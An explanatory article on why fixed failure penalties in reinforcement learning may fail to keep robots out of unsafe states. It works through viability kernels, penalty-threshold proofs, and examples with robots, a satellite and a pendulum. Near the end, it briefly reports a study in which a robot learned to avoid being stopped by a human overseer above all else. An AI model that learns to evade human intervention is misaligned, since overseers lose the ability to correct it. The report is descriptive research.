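# Why fixed penalties for unsafe states can fail in reinforcement learning with complex dynamics

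## How a failure penalty works and what it is meant to do

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A failure penalty is a constant that the designer subtracts from the reward whenever the agent reaches a state it should never reach, such as a robot lying on the ground. Engineers like this method because it changes only the reward, so any standard learning algorithm can be used with it. They often choose the size of the penalty by rule of thumb. Whether a penalty fixed before training can keep an agent out of unsafe states depends heavily on how long failure takes once it is unavoidable, how random the system is, how much risk the designer will accept, and whether the learning process can handle a large penalty.

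### A robot that can fall

*Bipedal Walker*, from Gymnasium, a public library of test problems, is a simple example of a task with a failure penalty. It simulates a two-legged robot with a motor at each hip and knee. The *state* describes the robot's situation at one moment with 24 numbers: the tilt and speed of the body, the position and speed of each joint, whether each foot touches the ground, and ten distance readings from a range-finder. An *action* sets the speed of the four motors. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* gives points for moving forward, a little over 300 for the whole course, minus a small amount for motor effort. A fall, meaning that the body touches the ground, subtracts 100 points and ends the episode (one attempt at the course).

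The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and corresponds to a time scale, the *horizon* τ, through γ = exp(−1/τ). With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The *value function* gives the highest return available from each state. The value of an action is the return from taking it once and acting as well as possible afterwards. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest value.

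### States that are already lost

The *failure set* contains the states that the designer rules out. The designer can define it without knowing how the robot moves. Another simulated walker in Gymnasium counts as unhealthy when its torso height leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0 or its tilt angle leaves the range −1 to 1, and users can change both ranges.

Such a list omits the states in which failure has not happened yet but can no longer be prevented. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. The car has not hit anyone yet, but the driver made the mistake some seconds earlier, by not slowing down while that could still have prevented the collision.

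In viability theory, a branch of control mathematics, the *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some sequence of actions avoids the failure set forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls it the largest safe set, and much of the later argument relies on that paper's definitions. A state outside the kernel is *unviable*. If the dynamics are deterministic, a robot that leaves the kernel cannot return without failing first, because any state with a failure-free path back would itself be in the kernel.

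Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, computed the complete kernel for a very simple running robot, an 80-kilogram point mass on a springy leg. The state, measured at the top of each hop, is the share of the robot's energy that is in height rather than forward speed. The only action is the angle at which the leg will land, between 0 and 30 degrees. They simulated every combination on a fine grid and found the kernel's edge at 0.675. Above that share, some leg angle always keeps the robot hopping. Below it, every angle leads either to an immediate fall or to a lower hop, and the hops keep getting lower until the body hits the ground. The robot may therefore keep running for several steps after a fall has become unavoidable.

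Researchers on legged robots use this idea because classical stability suits walking badly. *Modular Safety-Critical Control of Legged Robots* (2023), for example, treats safe walking as a matter of viability. *Koopman DCM* (2026) reports that in simulated sideways balancing, a humanoid fell in 45 of 90 trials when its controller planned ahead without regard to viability, and in none when the planner had to respect an estimated boundary of the viability kernel. On a wheeled two-legged robot, the same change cut falls from 30 to 15 in 90 trials. In those trials, the designers had to supply the boundary as a hard constraint in the planner. A failure penalty is meant to make the controller respect the boundary without anyone specifying where it is.

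### The penalised reward

The penalty turns the reward r into

r − p · 1_F

where 1_F equals 1 in the failure set and 0 everywhere else, and the weight p is a constant chosen before training. If the robot fails at step t and the episode ends there, its return drops by p·γᵗ. Nothing changes before the fall. Every unviable state on the way down still pays its usual reward, and the learning algorithm has to carry the penalty backwards, over many attempts, to the step that made the fall certain.

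That formula describes an *indicator penalty*, which is the same for every failure. A *graded penalty* multiplies p by a measure of how bad the violation is. Real reward functions mix the two. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run. It received a flat penalty of weight 100 when it ended an attempt by tipping too far, spinning or moving too fast, or colliding with itself. It also received graded penalties once a motor passed 80 per cent of its maximum torque or a joint passed 90 per cent of its range, and these grew with the excess. Both types count as fixed penalties here because their weights do not change during training.

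The effect of a failure penalty depends on whether the episode ends after the failure, as well as on the penalty's size, p. Ending the episode cuts off all later reward, so a robot that would have earned reward by staying up loses it in addition to p. Thomas and colleagues removed the "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step without a fall, from their test tasks because it implicitly encodes safety in this way. If the robot instead loses points at every step, it gains by ending the episode early, and p has to outweigh that gain as well.

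An agent can sometimes recover from failure, as when a robot falls, gets up and resumes walking. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) allows an agent that leaves the kernel to return to it, but only through the failure set. The reward available after recovery offsets part of the penalty, so the penalty has to be larger. Thomas and colleagues instead keep a failed agent in its failed state and apply a constant penalty C at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total of these penalties is 100·C at the moment of failure. A per-step penalty of 1 is therefore equivalent to a single penalty of 100, so comparing penalty sizes between papers means little without knowing which scheme each one used.

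### Shaping, but only in the loose sense

Strictly speaking, failure penalties are not *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, although engineers often classify them that way.

Shaping can go wrong by changing which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The rider went round in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near the start, since every lap included a stretch in the right direction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids this. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay

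F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel in pairs, and only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy receives the same constant, so their ranking stays as it was. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the problem. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.)

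Suppose a failure penalty is written as potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to −p in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, and a fallen robot stays down. The robot receives a shaping reward of −γp when it falls and (1 − γ)p at every later step. The discounted sum of the later rewards exactly cancels the penalty, as the theorem requires. This defeats the designer's purpose, because if the best policy under the original reward involves falling over, the penalty is meant to make some other policy best.

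The penalty should still preserve the ranking among policies that never fail, so that the robot walks as well as it can while staying up. An indicator penalty on the failure set does this because a policy that never fails never incurs it. Graded penalties that start before failure, like the torque penalties above, can alter the ranking.

### When a weight separates safe from unsafe

In an invented example with γ = 0.99, a careful gait earns 1 point a step forever, for a discounted return of 100. A lunge earns 10 points a step for 20 steps and then ends in a fall that became certain when the lunge began. Its return is 182 before any penalty. The penalty p arrives 20 steps after the lunge begins, so discounting reduces it to 82 per cent of its full size. With p = 60 the lunge returns 133, and with p = 100 it returns 100.3, still slightly more than walking, so in both cases the optimal policy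 falls. With p = 150 the lunge returns 59, and the optimal policy walks.

A weight *separates* safe from unsafe behaviour if, in every viable state, every action that keeps the agent viable has a higher value than every action that does not. Thomas and colleagues prove their result in this form. This condition is stronger than an optimal policy needs, since the best viable action only has to have a higher value than the best unviable one. Massiani and colleagues use a still stronger condition, which compares values across different states. In its simplest version, the highest value outside the kernel must be lower than the lowest value inside it, so an engineer could identify the kernel by applying a single threshold to the value function.

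For deterministic systems in which failure follows within a bounded time, some finite penalty weight is provably large enough to make optimal policies avoid failure, and so is every larger weight. If the weight is too small, an optimal policy may still fail and incur the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly than by driving carefully.

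Separation holds only once the calculation is finished, so it does not protect the agent during training. A model-free agent, which learns without a model of its own dynamics, has to fall several times before the penalty can influence it.

### What "complex dynamics" means here

Several properties make a system hard for a fixed penalty to handle, and most legged robots have all of them. Failure may come long after the action that caused it. Outcomes may be random, so the same action only sometimes ends in a fall. The system may be unstable, so that small errors grow quickly. Its motion may include contacts, such as a foot striking the ground, that change the robot's speeds instantly. The state may have many dimensions. Largely because of these properties, the system may also have a viability kernel that nobody can compute.

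Heim and Spröwitz could map their kernel because the state was a single number. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 100 points in that case, 100 million for a walker with four state variables, and 10⁴⁰ for the positions and speeds of the ten leg joints that Jeon and colleagues controlled. The same problem arises in computing a related set, the states from which a robot can return to a steady gait. Xia, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability*, call the standard grid method practically infeasible for realistic legged robots, and add that the robots' abrupt dynamics require an even finer grid. Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, say that an alternative based on polynomials is usually limited to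 about ten state variables. Their own, faster method handles a simplified planar walker. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that a kernel computed at finite resolution may include unsafe states, so a grid can mislead even when it is small enough to compute.

A failure penalty is attractive because the designer specifies only the failure set and leaves the kernel to the learning algorithm. Not knowing the kernel is a problem only when choosing p, because the necessary size of the penalty depends on how much reward an agent can collect outside the kernel and how long it can delay failure.

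### Three different claims

"A fixed penalty does not work" can mean three things, and writers on the subject do not always say which.

A fixed penalty can fail because no suitable weight exists. Whatever value of p the designer chooses, the solutions to the penalised problem are not exactly the intended policies. Massiani and colleagues show that this can happen when the designer tolerates a small but non-zero risk of failure. Better training would not help, because the mismatch is in the penalised problem itself.

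A fixed penalty can fail even when a suitable weight exists, because that weight may be unknown or very large. Massiani and colleagues give an explicit formula for a sufficient weight but acknowledge that its inputs are often hard to obtain. Without them, the designer has to guess. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei likewise note that, in practice, designers cannot check before training whether a given weight will make the agent as safe as they want.

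A fixed penalty can also fail when its weight makes the optimal policy safe, because the algorithm may not find that policy. Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too severe. The proofs assume exact values for every state, whereas in practice a neural network approximates them, and errors in the values of unviable states can distort those of viable ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with such approximation.

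A robot that falls over after training with p = 100 is consistent with all three cases. If it falls again after retraining with p = 1,000, the penalty might still be too small, or it might already be too large for the algorithm to learn from. Telling the cases apart requires either a proof or a system small enough to solve exactly.

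## When a large enough penalty is proved to work

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a sufficient finite penalty weight exists for deterministic systems with a bounded time to failure. Their theorem is the strongest argument for fixed penalties. When the weight is above a threshold, an optimal agent stays safe and does its task as well as any safe agent could.

### The constrained task and the penalised task

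The designer wants to solve a constrained task, which is to find the policy with the highest return among those that never enter the failure set. The agent starts in the viability kernel, because no such policy exists from any other state. This task is hard to solve directly because the designer would need to know which policies are safe.

The penalised task lets the agent choose any policy and scores it by

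G − p · ρ

where G is the return and ρ is the *discounted risk*. In discrete time, ρ equals γᵗ if the policy fails at step t, and 0 if it never fails. This is the familiar failure penalty written as a separate term.

Massiani and colleagues ask which values of p make every optimal policy of the penalised task also solve the constrained task. A guarantee that covered only some optimal policies would be of little use, because a learning algorithm may produce any of them. They call a value function *safe* when all of its optimal policies avoid failure from every viable state and earn the highest return possible for a safe policy.

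Once the value function is safe, the values inside the kernel no longer depend on p. Raising p from 150 to 15,000 lowers only the values of unviable states, so in theory a larger penalty than necessary does no harm.

### Comparing values on the two sides of the boundary

The proof rests on the condition that the highest value outside the kernel is lower than the lowest value inside it. In discrete time, the agent crosses the boundary in a single step that pays its own reward, so the condition has to include that reward:

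R_out + γ · (highest penalised value outside) < R_in + γ · (lowest value inside)

R_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that does.

To see why this is enough, suppose a policy starts in a viable state and eventually fails. A second policy can copy it up to the last viable state it visits, then switch to some policy that stays in the kernel forever. Both receive the same rewards before the switch. From the switch onwards, the failing policy receives at most the left side of the inequality, and the second policy receives at least the right side. The second policy's total is therefore strictly higher, so the failing policy is not optimal.

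Only safe policies remain as candidates. For them ρ is 0, so the penalised score equals the ordinary return, and the safe policy with the highest return solves the constrained task.

### Why a finite weight is enough

We must still show that a designer can always satisfy the condition by raising p. The right side has a lower bound that does not depend on p, because rewards are bounded and a safe policy never incurs the penalty.

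The left side, by contrast, falls without limit as the penalty p grows. Let T_f be the longest time the agent can delay failure after leaving the kernel, and let R_U be the highest reward for a single step in an unviable state. From any unviable state, the agent collects at most T_f + 1 rewards of size R_U, counting one in the failure state itself. The penalty then subtracts at least p · γ^(T_f), even if the agent delays failure as long as it can. Some finite p therefore lowers the values of all unviable states enough to satisfy the condition.

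Solving the inequality for p gives the discrete-time formula:

p* = [ R_U · (1 − γ^(T_f + 1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

Each part has a plain meaning:

- R_U · (1 − γ^(T_f + 1)) / (1 − γ) is a cap on what the agent can earn on the way down.
- (R_out − R_in) / γ is the most it can gain on the one step that crosses the boundary. The division by γ is there because that step comes before the others, and so discounting affects it less.
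- V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst viable state. A high V_min lowers the threshold, because an agent with a good safe option has more to lose.
- Dividing by γ^(T_f) makes up for the discounting of the penalty during the longest possible delay, and makes p* grow exponentially with T_f.

The earlier example of a careful gait and a lunge illustrates the formula. Suppose every step that stays in the kernel gives a reward of 1, so that V_min is 100 at γ = 0.99. The lunge gives a reward of 10 per step for 20 steps. Its first step takes the robot out of the kernel, and the robot falls 19 steps later, so T_f is 19. The cap on discounted reward is 182.1, the crossing step adds 9.1, and subtracting 100 leaves 91.2. Dividing by 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.826 gives p* = 110.4.

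The exact break-even point in this example is 100.4. The formula gives a value that is 10 too high because it allows for a final reward of 10 in the failure state, which the fallen robot does not collect.

### A formula that designers can rarely use

Any weight above p* is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work, as the lunge shows. Massiani and colleagues do find, though, that their continuous-time formula is exact in one toy model, a robot that can drive off a shelf. The larger problem is that the designer usually can't obtain the formula's inputs. T_f and R_U describe what happens outside the kernel, so the designer has to know where the kernel ends. V_min is even harder to obtain because it is the lowest value of the constrained task, and a designer who could compute it would already have solved the problem that the penalty was meant to make easier.

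Cruder inputs can replace some of these. In an independent and shorter proof, Thomas and colleagues assume only that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that failure comes within H* steps of the unsafe action. A safe policy then earns at least r_min a step forever, and an unsafe one earns at most r_max a step until it fails. The following charge for every step after failure is sufficient:

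C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^(H*) − r_max

For the lunge, with H* = 20, this gives an exact break-even penalty of 1.004 per step, or 100.4 if applied all at once. The calculation no longer depends on the kernel.

A simple bound on the penalty is only as good as the estimate of H*, the longest possible time to failure. In their experiments on simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues didn't know the true H*, so they set the horizon to 10 steps at γ = 0.99 and estimated the reward bounds from the data collected so far. If a designer applied the same 10 steps to the 20-step lunge, the formula would return a slightly negative number, suggesting that no penalty was necessary. Over 10 steps the lunge earns only 95.6, which is less than the 100 from walking. It overtakes walking only in the later steps, which the designer left out.

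### What the theorem assumes

T_f has to be a single number that limits the time to failure from every unviable state, and many standard models have no such number. Control engineers often assume *Lipschitz* dynamics, meaning that two nearby states can move apart only at a limited rate. In such a model, a state just outside the kernel behaves for a while almost exactly like its neighbour just inside. The time to failure therefore grows without limit as the state gets closer to the boundary.

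Massiani and colleagues reply that these models are accurate well inside the kernel, where engineers use them, but wrong at its edge. For example, a common linear model of walking implies that some robots that cannot avoid falling would take infinitely many steps to fall, whereas real falls take finitely many. Calculations with this and similar models also suggest that a walker who can avoid falling can stop within two steps. The paper also gives the example of a landing honeybee, which slows down in such a way that, according to the equations, it never reaches the surface. It lands anyway because its legs stick out.

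These examples make it plausible that walking robots have a bounded time to failure, but they do not show what the bound is. A system with finitely many states always has a bound, because an unviable trajectory cannot visit the same state twice before failing. If it could, the agent could repeat that loop forever and never fail, so the state would not be unviable.

Determinism is a stronger assumption, because the proof compares the failing policy with one that must switch away from it at exactly the last safe moment. Thomas and colleagues remark that determinism makes safety "essentially trivial" when the states fit in a table, and aim their own method at continuous problems. Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to noisy systems if the kernel is replaced by the smaller set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. For some robots that set is empty,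 since a hard enough push will knock them over from any position. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in that case, and recommend a limit on risk instead. Other proofs replace determinism with a different condition. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent working under a human overseer, derives a finite penalty by assuming that every unsafe policy causes a violation with at least some minimum probability.

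The proof assumes exact values for every state and also an agent that maximises only reward. Many popular algorithms maximise something slightly different. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds *entropy regularisation*, a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The strength of this bonus is called the temperature.

*Viability of Future Actions* shows that no finite penalty makes the optimal policy completely safe under entropy regularization, because the policy gives every action some probability, including actions that leave the kernel. However, for any tolerance above zero, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each such action below it. A large enough finite penalty also ensures that the most probable action in every viable state is safe. An engineer can therefore train with randomness and then deploy a robot that always takes the most probable action. But the necessary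 penalty rises with the temperature, so a penalty that was large enough can become too small when somebody raises the temperature, a setting that seems unrelated to safety.

They tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that starts upright. Tilting past 90 degrees counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90 points. The task reward favoured an angle of 40 degrees, where the motor was too weak to hold the pendulum. Under every trained policy, the pendulum leaned towards the target and stopped before the point of no return, even though the learning algorithm was not given that point's location.

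### How the task reward moves the threshold

The pendulum needed a substantial penalty because its reward gave it an incentive to leave the kernel. Other rewards create less of this incentive, or none. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate this in *Safe Value Functions* with a satellite whose single thruster points towards or away from the planet.

The state consists of the satellite's distance from the planet and its speed along that line. It fails if the distance drops to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. The target is a stationary point at distance 10. The researchers divided the state space into a grid of 401 by 301 points, let the thruster change once a second, and set γ to 0.6. The continuous equations violate the assumption about time to failure, but the grid satisfies it because it is finite. It is also small enough for a computer to find both the kernel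 and the value function by brute force. They then kept the physics fixed and changed only the reward:

| Task reward | Penalty needed for a safe value function |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target point, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
| 0 everywhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 whenever the speed is 2 or more, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

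When the only reward is at the target, the satellite can't gain any reward by failing, because it can reach the target from every viable state but from no unviable one. The penalty is needed only to push the values of unviable states strictly below zero.

Substituting a reward for being at roughly the right distance gives the learning algorithm more feedback, but it also rewards a satellite that is moving through that band of distances too fast to stop. These unintended rewards raise the values of unviable states, and with a penalty of 1, some unviable states still had higher values than some viable ones.

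The penalty of 111 is 44 times the highest return possible in the task, since a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to only 2.5 when γ = 0.6. The penalty is this large mostly because of discounting. If the failure comes six steps later, a penalty of 111 lowers the return by just 5.2.

The cost on speed causes the opposite problem. It lowers the values of viable states, because a satellite that is moving fast but can still save itself has to pay for the manoeuvre. Some of these states were worth less than states from which the satellite was certain to be lost, until the penalty reached 136. (Both figures refer to the comparison of values across the whole state space, so a smaller weight might already produce safe behaviour.)

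Massiani and colleagues call a reward *benign* if it adds points only inside the kernel or subtracts them only outside. Benign rewards never raise the threshold and may lower it. A designer who knows only part of the kernel can still place the rewards there. For the satellite, rewarding the right distance only at low speed would remove much of the reward available outside the kernel.

Even when almost any penalty works, the margin can be small. With zero reward everywhere and a penalty of 1, the two sides of the condition differed by only 0.0054. That difference is large enough for a proof or a brute-force calculation, but an approximate method could easily miss it.

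### When falling early is the best policy

Negative rewards inside the kernel can raise the threshold, and they can also make failing better than staying safe. Suppose a robot loses 0.5 points at every step while it is upright, perhaps for the energy its motors use, and that a fall ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, staying up forever has a return of −0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = −50. An immediate fall with a penalty of 10 has a return of −10. The optimal policy is to fall at once, and a perfect learning algorithm would find it.

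The penalty has to exceed 50 to change this. The threshold is still 50 if the fall takes 20 steps, as long as the robot keeps losing 0.5 a step on the way down, because whenever it hits the ground, it replaces a future worth −50 with a penalty of p.

Making the agent more far-sighted makes the problem worse when staying up loses points. At γ = 0.999, staying up is worth −500, so a penalty of 100, which was ample before, is now too small to stop the robot from falling. Far-sightedness helps in the lunge example. At the same γ, the lunge earns 198 and careful walking earns 1,000, so the robot walks without any penalty. Massiani and colleagues likewise note that a longer horizon helps the penalty count against the action that caused the failure, but can also raise p* if safe behaviour loses points.

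Ending an attempt early to escape further costs can trap a learning algorithm even when it is not the best policy. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots the scores of many policies for balancing a pendulum, with attempts ending once the pendulum tilts too far. When the score consisted of costs, ending attempts early created a false optimum, a policy that beat all similar policies by driving the pendulum straight to the limit. A penalty for ending the attempt, or a bonus for each step before the end, reduced this problem. Converting the costs into rewards between 0 and 1 also helped and left no penalty to tune, but it slowed optimisation in a separate test.

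Something similar may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a simulated robot arm learns to reach a goal between pillars. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the policy ended up colliding in every attempt unless it received an additional penalty for coming close to a pillar. The researchers regarded this as a failure to learn and let later episodes continue after a collision, but they do not trace the cause. Their reward subtracts a constant and the distance to the goal at every step, so an early collision would have prevented further deductions.

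### Bonuses for staying alive

The usual remedy is an alive bonus of b points for every step before failure. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) is an early example in simulated locomotion. A two-legged robot received 0.2 points per step and a four-legged one 0.05, in addition to a reward for forward speed and small penalties for motor effort and hard impacts. The researchers warned that without the bonus, those penalties might produce a policy that ended each attempt as quickly as possible. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human motion, includes a constant survival reward for the same reason and to keep the total reward positive.

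An alive bonus is a failure penalty in another form. An agent that fails at step t, ending the episode, has collected

b · (1 − γᵗ) / (1 − γ) = b / (1 − γ) − γᵗ · b / (1 − γ)

The part without t is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The rest is a penalty of b / (1 − γ) at the moment of failure. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as a penalty of 20.

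For the robot that loses 0.5 a step, the bonus and the penalty add up. With p = 10, the bonus has to supply the other 40, so any b above 0.4 keeps the robot upright. The bonus also has an advantage over a one-off penalty, because its total value grows with the agent's horizon. At γ = 0.999, a bonus of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 500, which equals the total the robot loses by staying upright. A designer who sets the bonus above the largest loss per step makes the net reward positive at every step before failure, and does not need to revise the bonus when γ changes.

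This removes the incentive to enter an unsafe state to escape further negative rewards, but a robot can still get a higher return by lunging to collect reward quickly and then falling.

A large bonus can also hurt performance. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, excluding the bonus when scoring the trained policies. A bonus of 1 clearly gave the best results. With no bonus, the algorithm had trouble finding even a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

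The theorem does not predict that neglect, because every policy that never falls receives the same total bonus, so the one that walks best should still score highest. The neglect more likely arises during training, because standing still is easy to discover and already earns a high reward, whereas early attempts at walking end in falls that forfeit the bonus. Massiani and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged hopper with a failure penalty of 500. At higher temperatures, some policies hopped forward as intended, and others stood still and collected the reward for being upright.

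If a task already gives high rewards, losing the rest of them when an episode ends can be a severe penalty by itself. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a human expert could stop a robot that was about to go wrong, and each stop ended the episode. The researchers set the explicit reward for each stop to zero, but the robot still learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. They solved the problem by including the estimated value of the next state in the learning update after a stop, as if the robot had been able to continue, even though the episode still ended.

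## How delay before failure raises the penalty needed

A robot that takes a fatal action collects the reward for it at once and pays for it only when it hits the ground. If that happens T_f steps later, discounting has multiplied the penalty by γ^(T_f), which is the same as exp(−T_f/τ). Let B be what the robot gains by taking the fatal action instead of a safe one, before any penalty. The penalty deters it only if

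p · exp(−T_f/τ) > B, or p > B · exp(T_f/τ)

The ratio of delay to horizon therefore matters more than the delay itself. At γ = 0.99, a 10-step delay reduces the penalty's discounted value by only about a tenth, but every further 69 steps doubles the weight needed. Massiani and colleagues warn that the weight can become extremely large when the agent is short-sighted, meaning that τ is much smaller than T_f. A suitable weight still exists in such cases, but a designer who picks a round number like 100 has no particular reason to expect it to be large enough.

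### A robot on a shelf

*Safe Value Functions* works out the effect of this delay exactly for a robot that drives along a shelf of length L at speed v. If the robot drives off the near edge, it falls for T_f seconds and then breaks. The reward deliberately favors falling. The robot gains 1 point per second while falling and loses 1 point per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing.

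A robot at the near edge has two sensible options. Driving to the far end costs it τ(1 − exp(−L/(vτ))) in discounted points. Falling earns it τ(1 − exp(−T_f/τ)), followed by a penalty that discounting has reduced to p · exp(−T_f/τ). Setting the two options equal and solving for p gives

p* = τ · (2 − exp(−L/(vτ))) · exp(T_f/τ) − τ

A shelf of length 1 takes 5 seconds to cross at a speed of 0.2. With a horizon of 1 second, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 second, 39 if it lasts 3 seconds, and 295 if it lasts 5.

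Lengthening the fall from 1 second to 5 raises the penalty needed 67-fold, almost entirely because of discounting. The robot's gain from falling, B, rises only from 1.63 to 1.99, because the reward for falling can never add up to more than 1 at this horizon.

### Looking further ahead helps, up to a point

On the shelf, with a 1-second fall, lengthening the horizon τ reduces the penalty needed, p*, only up to a point. p* drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 6.9 at τ = 0.5 and 4.4 at τ = 1. It reaches a minimum of about 4.2 near τ = 1.5, then rises to 5.0 at τ = 5 and 5.4 at τ = 10.

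The penalty needed rises because a far-sighted robot also counts the full loss from driving to safety. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 points on the drive and earns 1 from the fall, so the penalty has to exceed 6. The threshold stops at 6 only because the robot stops losing points once it reaches the far end.

Massiani and colleagues advise choosing τ mainly based on the time to failure. This is awkward in practice because changing τ can also change which safe behaviour is best. For instance, a robot with a longer horizon may accept a slow start in exchange for a faster gait later, which the designer may not want.

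### A bound from the range of rewards

The shelf formula needs a complete description of the robot. The cruder bound from Thomas and colleagues needs only the range of rewards and the longest possible delay, here H steps. It requires the highest possible return from an unsafe action to be lower than the lowest possible return from a safe one:

[r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

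Solving for C gives the per-step charge

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

or a single penalty of C / (1 − γ). The table shows that single penalty for rewards between 0 and 1, with the delays converted to seconds for a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second.

| Delay in steps | Delay at 50 Hz | Share of penalty left after discounting (γ = 0.99) | Single penalty needed (γ = 0.99) | Single penalty needed (γ = 0.999) |
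|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 90% | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 2 s | 37% | 173 | 105 |
| 500 | 10 s | 0.7% | 15,100 | 649 |

At γ = 0.99, a robot that earned the maximum reward forever would collect a discounted total of 100 points. A 10-second delay requires a penalty about 150 times that total.

Raising γ to 0.999 sharply reduces that penalty, but only because no reward in this example is negative. If rewards range from −1 to 1 and the delay is 100 steps, the bound rises from 446 at γ = 0.99 to 1,210 at γ = 0.999.

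The required penalty also depends on the control rate. If an engineer doubles the rate from 50 Hz to 100 Hz but leaves γ at 0.99 and keeps the same range of rewards per step, a 2-second delay takes 200 steps instead of 100, and the required penalty rises from 173 to 646. Halving the rewards per step, to keep the reward per second the same, still leaves the required penalty at 323. Keeping the discount horizon the same in seconds would require raising γ to about 0.995.

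### An algorithm that recalculates its penalty

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. After each attempt at the task, it refits a group of neural networks that predict the robot's next state and reward. It then recalculates C from the bound, using the lowest and highest rewards so far. Next, it simulates short runs from states the robot has visited, using a randomly chosen network to predict each step. The value function and the policy learn from a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent simulated data. A simulated fall carries the same penalty as a real one, so the agent can learn from some falls without the robot having to fall.

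With their settings of H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound comes to

C > 0.106 · r_max − 1.106 · r_min

The lowest reward affects the required penalty about ten times as much as the highest. If rewards have ranged from −1 to 3, the equivalent single penalty is 142, and one step with a reward of −2 raises it to 253. The lowest reward matters this much because the calculation compares unsafe behaviour with a safe policy that earns the worst reward forever, which a real robot would hardly ever have to do. This extra caution may partly make up for an H that is too small, but that isn't guaranteed.

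H also sets the length of the simulated runs. H should ideally exceed the true longest delay, but prediction errors build up as the runs get longer. When a system fails slowly, SMBPO therefore needs both a larger penalty and accurate predictions further ahead.

The researchers tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Cheetah, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward and lost a little for effort. A violation meant falling over or, for Cheetah, touching the ground with its head, and it ended the attempt. The researchers ran each algorithm five times per robot and plotted average return against total violations during training. SMBPO matched or beat the returns of four model-free safety methods with far fewer violations.

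Unlike SMBPO, those four methods could not simulate falls, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. A better control is the same algorithm with C = 0, which learned about as quickly but fell more often. In a separate test with hand-picked values of C, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower progress on the task.

This is good evidence that a penalty works when failure comes quickly, but it is little evidence about long delays. Simulated runs of 10 steps worked only slightly better than runs of 5, and over 10 steps discounting reduces the penalty by less than a tenth.

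### Charging for failure earlier

Because delay weakens the penalty, the designer can try to impose it sooner. When one unviable state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earlier one. In the shelf example with a 5-second fall, a penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 295, but a penalty of 24 is enough if it is imposed halfway down, and 2 is enough at the edge of the shelf. If the attempt also ends at the edge, so that the robot gets no reward for falling, a penalty of 1 is enough.

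Penalising the agent before it fails works only if the designer can recognise states from which failure is certain. The edge of a shelf is an easy case. For a walking robot, a designer might penalise a large tilt of the body, but with a loose limit the penalty comes only shortly before the failure. A strict limit also penalises stumbles from which the robot could have recovered, so the optimal policy may avoid safe movements.

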